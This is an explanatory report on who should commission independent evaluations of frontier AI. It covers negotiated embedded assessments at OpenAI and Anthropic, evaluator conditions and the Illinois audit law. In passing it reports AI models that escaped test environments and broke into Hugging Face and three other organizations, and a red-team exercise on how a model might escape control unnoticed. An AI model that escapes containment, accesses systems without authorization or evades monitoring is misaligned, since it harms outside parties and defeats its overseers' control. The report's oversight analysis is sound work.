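# Who should commission independent evaluations of frontier AI: the law, the developer and evaluator, or both?

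## What is an independent evaluation, and what does commissioning one involve?

An independent evaluation of frontier AI is an examination of a highly capable AI system, or of the company behind it, by people whom that company does not own, employ or govern. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They test their own models at length, and in recent years they have also let in outsiders, including non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), commercial firms, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of these reviews are negotiated, meaning that the company and the reviewer agree to the review and settle its terms between them. Lawmakers have also begun to mandate some reviews, and a company can be obliged to undergo a mandated review by a law, regulator or court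 order. People who want more scrutiny of AI disagree about which route is better.

The case for using outsiders is partly about skill and partly about incentives. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that internal teams know their own systems best, but that external assessors bring independent methods and specialist knowledge that a developer may lack. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer has to judge whether a model is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early.

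"Does not own, employ or govern" is a weak test, because a consultancy that earns most of its income from other work for the developer would pass it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter conditions. Under these, evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control, meaning the right to decide what their own report says.

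### What reviewers examine

Most outside reviews so far have tested what a model can do. The reviewer gives the model tasks that could help someone cause harm, such as writing working attack code or giving instructions for making a controlled substance, and records how far it gets. Reviewers increasingly also test propensities, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked, such as deceiving its user.

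A product can be fairly safe even if its model has a dangerous capability, because developers put safeguards around the model. They train it to refuse some requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, limit the tools it may use, and monitor its activity. Reviewers attack these safeguards to see whether they hold, which is called red-teaming. Testing the same model with the safeguards switched off helps a great deal, because it shows the worst case. Testing the normal version then gives some idea of how hard the worst case is to bring about.

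An evaluation can also cover the developer's own practices. The reviewer reads decision records and interviews staff to learn who may approve a release, what happens after a monitor raises an alert, and how the company guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without any of the safeguards). Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and found comparatively little outside review of this sort, a gap they think is serious. They call the mistake it invites "abstraction error". For example, a reviewer might correctly conclude that the flagship chatbot is well controlled but miss a research version, used only inside the company, that has much broader permissions. Or the company might give a system a new tool a few days after the reviewer tests it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine computing hardware,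 since chips that nobody can account for might be running a model the auditor hasn't been shown.

### Testing, verifying and auditing

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference matters here because a law that requires one does not automatically produce the other.

Testing produces a measurement. For example, a model might solve 14 of 40 hacking tasks, but that score alone doesn't establish what counts as a pass.

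Verifying means establishing whether a statement somebody has made is true. The statement could be a figure for the computing power used to train a model, or a broad safety claim. Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) to design whole reviews this way, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo has agreed to check four such claims at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that training gave the models no incentive for subversion, and another is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. A practical advantage of verification, which Apollo also notes, is that the reviewer can look at secret material and publish only the verdict. Readers must then take the verdict on trust, so the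 reviewer's independence matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

Auditing means checking claims or conduct against a stated standard and reporting a conclusion. It usually involves both testing and verifying. The standard may come from a statute, industry practice, or the developer's own safety framework, the document in which a developer publishes how it will identify and manage severe risks. Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model above a certain hacking ability until a particular safeguard is in place. The auditor tests the model's hacking ability, verifies that the safeguard exists, and reports whether the company followed its rule. The company can pass this audit even if the rule is weak.

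Two audits against the same standard can also deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish them. At the first level, a small team spends a few weeks on one system and largely takes the company's account at face value. It might conclude that, in that time and with that access, it found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At the second, auditors spend months, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and can confirm that the company followed its release procedure in a given case. The third involves years of oversight and the authority to examine any area of concern. The fourth aims to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. The researchers stress that their cost estimates are loose. They put an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at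 the second, and several million dollars a year at the third and fourth. In January 2026 they judged that nobody could yet carry out the top two levels.

The levels differ in how the review is set up as well as in effort. At the third level, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body must receive the unredacted report. The auditor's technical skill cannot satisfy either condition.

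### The seven decisions in commissioning

Commissioning here covers the seven decisions that bring about and shape a review: whether and when it happens, who chooses the reviewer, who pays, who sets the scope, who grants access, who receives and publishes the result, and who must act on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) works through an overlapping list for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. That list covers what a developer and an evaluator should agree on, so it assumes a willing developer, and it has no separate question about the choice of reviewer or the fee.

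A developer that decides case by case when to hold a review can also decide not to hold one. Charnock and colleagues warn that it may invite reviewers in when it expects good news. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the developer time to tidy up before each review. Reviews can also be triggered by events that change the risk, such as a serious incident or a jump in capability. UK AISI, the British state evaluator, has suggested several triggers, including a model overtaking the previous best while still in training. However, often only the developer can see that a trigger has occurred.

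The party that chooses an evaluator need not be the one that pays for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, and is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Under both arrangements, the evaluator gets access only with Anthropic's consent. A regulator could also choose the evaluator and require the company to pay.

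The scope sets which questions the reviewer may ask, and access largely determines whether the reviewer can answer them. The most limited form is "black-box" access, in which the reviewer sends the model prompts and reads the replies, much as a customer would. "White-box" access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. Access to records and staff interviews is separate, and a developer can grant one kind of access freely while restricting another. Most evaluators in the survey by Brundage and colleagues had only black-box access, under confidential contracts written for the particular evaluation. A legislature that ordered a review on a broad subject but left access to be negotiated could easily end up with the same arrangement. Charnock and colleagues would instead require developers to provide any additional information evaluators request unless they give a specific reason for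 refusing.

The public may learn nothing, learn only that a review took place, or receive a detailed report with evidence. Developers normally want the right to have confidential material redacted before publication, and the main question is how narrow that right is. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

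Even a thorough, public report may change nothing. Charnock and colleagues list where a reviewer might take a serious unresolved finding: to no designated recipient, a designated senior employee, the board or another oversight body, or a government body. Only a government body could force a change that the company and its board did not want.

### Four basic forms

The yearly audit of a listed company, one whose shares trade on a stock exchange, is a familiar example of a review that is partly mandated and partly negotiated. The law requires the audit every year and requires the company to publish the auditor's opinion. Auditing standards fix much of what the auditor must examine. But the company picks the audit firm, negotiates the fee and pays it. In this first basic form, the law requires the review and the company hires the reviewer. Illinois has chosen something close to this for AI.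 According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party each year for an independent audit of their compliance.

The law plays no such part in a wholly negotiated review. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one in which six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. The two sides agreed on rules that set the scope of the team's access. Theirs is one of four such agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

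The law can also require a review and let the regulator choose the reviewer. British financial regulators can appoint an outside expert to report on a bank and charge the bank for it. Or the state can do the review with its own staff. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

| Decision | Wholly negotiated | Ordered by law, company hires the reviewer (yearly audit of a listed company) | Ordered by law, regulator chooses the reviewer | Carried out by the state |
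|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and when | Company and reviewer agree | Law: every year | Law, or the regulator when it has a concern | Law or the agency; sometimes continuous |
| Who chooses the reviewer | Company and reviewer, by mutual consent | Company, normally through a committee of its board | Regulator | Agency assigns its own staff |
| Who pays | Whoever the parties agree on: company, reviewer or donor | Company | Usually the company | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |
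| Who sets the scope | Company and reviewer | Law and auditing standards, mostly | Regulator | Agency, within its legal powers |
| Who grants access | Company, as far as the contract goes | Company; if it withholds evidence, the auditor can qualify or withhold the opinion | Company, under a legal duty | Company, under a legal duty; officials can often enter its premises |
| Who receives and publishes the result | Open to agreement, often with a redaction right | Board receives the details; company publishes the auditor's opinion | Regulator receives it and may keep it private | Agency receives it; law governs what becomes public |
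| Who must act on it | Nobody, unless the contract provides for it | Board and management, with a securities regulator behind them | Company, when the regulator uses its powers | Company, when the agency uses its powers |

These are simplified types, and the last column describes a state reviewer with legal powers. State evaluators of AI have mostly worked without such powers. Brundage and colleagues count the British and American institutes' pre-release testing of models among today's third-party assessments, in which participation is voluntary. So a review is not mandatory just because a government conducts it. In a combined regime, the law fixes some of the seven decisions and leaves the others to agreement, as it already does for audits of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues favor something close to this for AI, with private auditors doing the work under government oversight, largely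 because they doubt that governments can build and keep enough expertise in such a fast-moving field.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of unreleased models, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Charnock and colleagues recount. Few outside testers could have noticed such incidents, because they typically received a finished or nearly finished model over a remote connection shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*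 (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate afterwards. By September the chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, but no law required this, and each company kept considerable control over whom it would admit and what they would see.

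## What have AI developers and evaluators agreed without being compelled?

The September promises went well beyond what developers had usually offered. In its account of external testing, OpenAI says that it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4 in 2023. Outside teams apply their own methods and report a claim about a particular capability. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's hacking, the feasibility of its plans for laboratory work, how long it could work by itself, and whether it would deceive people or undermine oversight.

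Testers in this position mostly have black-box access to a nearly finished model. They can learn a fair amount about the model this way but very little about how the company built it, so they have to ask. METR acknowledged this in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It judged that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk of the kinds it was studying, such as AI greatly speeding up AI research. METR based that judgment on its test results and the model's reasoning traces (the text the model writes while working through a problem), but also on OpenAI's assertions about matters such as the model's expected capabilities and the pressures on it during training. If one of those assertions had been wrong, the tests might well not have revealed it.

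Pre-release testing continues. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. By then, METR had started assessing companies as well as models. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR describes its GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward in judging the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, and says this inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry.

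Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about the models' capabilities, the company's internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, then wrote a single public report. METR says, in a thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies could approve those disclosures but had no editorial control. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically instead of following product launches. This partly prevents a company from inviting reviewers only when it expects good news, although any of the four could still decline next time.

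METR also drew on an exercise in which one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026. According to Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, the tester had to imagine being an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how it might start operating outside the company's control without getting caught. The exercise was small, but a tester inside the company can try out its real defenses, whereas an outsider has to rely on someone's description of them.

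### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, which made six days in total. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.)

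Six days was not enough time for three people to read the material themselves. They acknowledge in their report that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often lacked key details and was sometimes wrong or overconfident. These problems don't show that the investigators got the main story wrong, but they do show that a shortage of time can weaken a review even when the company hands over a great deal of material. In this case, OpenAI controlled how much time the investigators had.

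The other review looked at how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The two worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes.

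METR and Redwood had deep access, but the publication terms were poor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not reliably tell whether anything important was missing. Both groups had accepted these terms, and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI said the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards and would shape later research with outside evaluators.

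### The pledges and the White House Accord

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it he pledged to bring independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

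An essay and a social media post are a weak basis for holding anyone to a commitment. They dealt mainly with access, one of the seven commissioning decisions, and even there the benchmark was loose. Altman's phrase "employee-like access" could mean the access given to a new hire in sales or to the researcher who runs the company's own safety tests. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) is more specific about what such access is for. In it, Anthropic says evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, speak directly to employees, and report incidents. Anthropic adds that many of the details are still unsettled.

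The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and it covers internal controls and outside auditors.

The accord matters here mainly because OpenAI cites it. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments in November, it said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro). The company did not mention Altman's pledge, and thezvi reads the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating to the weaker of its two commitments. Even a narrow independent assessment of safety controls can satisfy the commitment OpenAI cited.

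Commentators disagree about how voluntary this was. ITPro reads the reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and notes that California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. thezvi stresses that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Both seem partly right, since OpenAI had strong reasons to announce something but no outside body could dictate what the agreements contained.

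### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on November 16 that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, which means understanding models by examining their internal workings. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they address the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

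Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has also published detailed terms, which thezvi quotes and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarizes from a TechCrunch report. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses, and a "checkpoint" is a version of the model saved partway through training. A dash means that a term is unconfirmed, though the agreement may well contain one.

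| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer, in two stages | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; preliminary agreement on a further assessment, of monitoring | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations | Monitoring and debugging training runs, using model internals |
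| Length | Four months, six people | — | Six weeks from early December 2026 | — |
| Payment | — | METR says it takes no funding from AI companies | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace | — |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | — | — | OpenAI must approve them, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | — |
| Access | Relevant code and datasets, training results with reasoning and rewards, checkpoints; employees whom OpenAI authorizes | Checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records for the one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected evaluations; transcripts; safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's words |
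| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI says that it redacts confidential information | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI says that it redacts confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports; staff conversations usable only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | METR can publish after redaction | One report, with nothing on internal-only models; an OpenAI board committee gets the full version | Findings as the work goes on; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
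| Dispute route | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board committee; Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly | — |

Apollo cannot publish a fact solely because OpenAI staff mentioned it in conversation. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that the team skipped a planned test, for example, Apollo must get a formal attestation from OpenAI or establish the fact from other evidence, such as the test records, before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

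A rule like this makes some sense, because one employee's recollection can be mistaken and the company may know better. But it works badly for the things an evaluator most needs staff to tell it. If nobody wrote a problem down, the evaluator may be unable to prove it independently, and then the company decides whether the public hears about it. Declining would do OpenAI some harm, because Apollo can report the refusal, but readers would still not learn what the engineer said.

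Transluce faces a different restriction. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars them from publishing results on such models, so its public report will cover only released models. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased at the time, so a similar finding by Transluce would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not the public. That is much better than leaving the finding with the team responsible for the model, but it depends on the committee being willing to act.

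On other points Transluce's terms are fairly good. It can ask for more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Transluce can also run some of its own tools and tests on the models. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

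METR's arrangement looks the least finished. In the announcement, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI says only that it intends to conduct two assessments with METR. METR would be free to set its own priorities and run its own experiments within the selected training run, but the restriction to that run is a problem. In October, METR had published a proposal for assessing the alignment of unreleased models, which said that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the actual assessment will be "less expansive" than this proposal.

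It is hard to see Goodfire's work as an independent evaluation in the same sense. Its staff will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, so if Goodfire later assessed those runs, it would partly be assessing its own work. To thezvi, the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though welcome as such. thezvi also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI counts Goodfire among its four independent assessors, which makes the program look somewhat larger than it is.

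### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic moved faster than OpenAI and chose a very different kind of evaluator. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, it named the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this area, so the figure is not the price of a review.

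Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two firms have other business with each other. Anthropic said that it would fund the work because it was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that the company was announcing an arrangement while saying that things shouldn't work that way.

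One argument for the choice is that a large consultancy can hire quickly, while a small nonprofit would struggle to keep permanent teams in several companies at once. A large consultancy also already knows how businesses use AI, and Anthropic says this practical experience will inform the evaluations. But a consultancy that earns money by helping clients deploy AI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply the AI.

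The partnership is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it would announce other evaluators in the coming weeks and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers. Anthropic was also in talks with METR about joining some embedded evaluation, with METR funding its own participation.

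METR can make such an offer because it has other backers. It has roughly $71 million in commitments, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and says it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives. That removes the most direct financial pressure, but critics still question METR's independence. According to The Straits Times, they include the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and point to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In a field this small, an evaluator's staff are likely to have friends and former colleagues at the companies they review, whoever pays their salaries.

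### Measured against the evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the day that Anthropic named Accenture. Its five minimum conditions concern independence, variety among evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. Several signatories evaluate AI themselves, so the letter is a good guide to the terms evaluators would set if they could.

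Neither company clearly meets the condition on independence with every evaluator it has named. A fee is permissible if it doesn't depend on the findings, so Anthropic's payments to Accenture could be acceptable, but their other dealings may not be, depending largely on their size. Among OpenAI's evaluators, Transluce comes close to meeting the condition because it receives no fee and has editorial control over its report. But the signatories want full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that bars publication about a whole class of models.

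OpenAI does better on variety. The signatories want several organizations with different expertise, each free to say where its conclusions differ from those of the others and of company staff. OpenAI started with four, but their assignments differ a good deal, which limits how usefully they can disagree. METR and Apollo are the most likely to produce comparable findings, because both will examine what training may have taught a model to do. Anthropic had named one evaluator by September and promised others.

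The AI Evaluator Forum accepts some secrecy, so the disagreement about transparency is over how much to allow. Its letter allows a time-limited redaction process, but only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement also lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information", which on paper is a far broader category because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. The letter's signatories also want prompt and unfiltered communication with the company's board. Transluce does well on this because it can take concerns directly to the board committee.

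Protection from retaliation may be harder to secure by agreement. The letter calls for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Transluce's published terms include no promise about lawsuits. Transluce takes no fee that OpenAI could withhold, but OpenAI could decline to go ahead with the fuller assessment in 2027. Accenture is more exposed, because Anthropic could end both the evaluation contract and their other work together.

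OpenAI has signed terms that give evaluators less access than the open letter recommends, while Anthropic has promised access close to the recommended level. The letter's standard is access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, except for the data of customers and other third parties. This includes the systems, tools and physical spaces open to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, as well as candid one-to-one conversations. Transluce says outright that its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says that its evaluators' access will be, but given OpenAI's terms, it seems wise to wait for the contract before relying on that promise.

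The signatories also want companies and evaluators to turn such conditions into enforceable standards, and cite AEF-1, the forum's own set of minimum operating conditions, as an example. METR was an early adopter, using AEF-1 for its Frontier Risk Report. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in the final report. A common form should make reviews easier to compare, but it doesn't by itself improve their terms.

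Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce announced terms that fall short of the letter on both access and publication. This hardly counts against Transluce, which disclosed the shortfall itself. An evaluator that turns down a weak agreement gets no access, and the developer can approach a less demanding evaluator.

### Who decides what the public reads

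Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or let it dictate different terms to each of them. OpenAI answers in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, that the assessors can publish their findings once it has redacted confidential information, and that they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

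The Straits Times reports that the companies worry evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. The same evaluators do work for several rivals. This explains the company-issued devices and the screening of staff, but it doesn't explain the secrecy about internal-only models as well. An alignment test result might reveal that such a model exists, but it would rarely help a competitor build one.

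Publication terms improved between the summer and November. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from their monitoring review, but Transluce and Apollo can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Evaluators negotiated this improvement within a few months and without any law, which is probably the best evidence so far for relying on negotiation.

The improvement is limited because nobody outside OpenAI's organization settles disputes over redactions. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about one, the dispute goes to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of its foundation's board.

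### "Employee-like" access

Critics contrast the November agreements with Altman's phrase. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help reviewers find blind spots. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If someone OpenAI hasn't selected approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, WXPR reports. An employee with an awkward concern might well decide not to raise it.

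Access to Slack matters for a similar reason. A reviewer who receives documents on request has to know what to ask for, but one who can read ordinary staff conversations may find a problem that nobody thought to mention. Slack is also probably where an indiscreet reviewer could do a company the most harm.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those most important for assessing key safety claims. Choosing access to fit a list of claims is defensible in a pilot, but it differs from what Altman's phrase suggested and is less likely to uncover problems outside that list.

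OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they feared the company was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI defended the program in a statement to NPR. WXPR gives no reason for the dismissals from either side, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI was punishing support for outside review. Korbak's criticism of the access terms doesn't depend on why he was fired, and Transluce's own description of its access supports it.

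In early December, Apollo's chief of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had committed to. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Meinke said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented OpenAI's planned initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

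The two accounts may be compatible. Apollo's assessment has two stages, and Chen was talking about the initial access. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. However, one run can't support all four of the claims that Apollo agreed to check. It could provide evidence on whether training gave that model an incentive for subversion. To establish that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would need to see how OpenAI's staff use them and what the models did.

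Outside experts told TechCrunch that such a narrow scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as the company intends. In a memo, Nightingale called the access insufficient and said Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo's terms let it publish such a result and list the questions it couldn't assess, but it would still need OpenAI's consent to get the missing evidence.

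## What does the law require of frontier developers, and what is proposed?

A law could require developers to hand over evidence they would rather withhold, but very few such laws exist yet. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors, though the audits don't start until 2028. California has passed rules for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. New York's legislature removed outside review from its main AI safety bill, and a later bill to restore it has not got past committee, according to the latest record. The European Commission has the strongest power of these bodies because it can demand access to a model and appoint its own experts to evaluate it.

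### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Springfield Business Journal quotes him as saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. Much of SB 315 follows earlier laws in California and New York, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as a significant step beyond those two states.

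The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the computing total. The thresholds closely track those in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The revenue test excludes a well-funded start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold before it earns that much. Such a company would still have to publish a short report with each new model, but it wouldn't need an auditor.

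The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A company that crosses the thresholds after that has 90 days before it becomes subject to the requirement to retain an auditor every year. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports could be published well after January 2028.

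The law requires audits only on a fixed schedule. A company could release a far more capable model a week after an audit, and the law wouldn't require another until the following year. A serious accident wouldn't trigger one either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but the report doesn't lead to an outside review. The definition of such an incident is also narrow. Most of it concerns death, injury or catastrophic damage, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met this definition.

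The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, but no official checks this in advance. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have settled standards, but people are still writing the ones for frontier model safety, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide how much work is enough.

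The act bars an auditor and a developer from having a "financial interest" in each other, but doesn't define the phrase. In accounting, it usually means something like owning shares or making a loan. By that definition, Accenture could probably audit Anthropic even though the two companies do other business together. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions are stricter.

### How much of the standard the developer writes

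The Illinois auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which deals mainly with the developer's safety framework. The developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures it takes in response, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company, such as a model getting around oversight.

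The legislature chose the subjects but left the developer to decide most of what to commit to on each. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a pathogen until two separate teams have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Another promises to consider appropriate mitigations for such a model. Both could pass an audit because both have covered the subject. The company with the vaguer promise would find it easier to pass, because an auditor can establish that a team never tested a safeguard but will struggle to show that managers failed to consider something.

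A developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. It has to review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that expects to break one of its own rules can relax the rule first, and the auditor will then assess the company against the new version. Having to publish a justification is some restraint, since it may embarrass the company.

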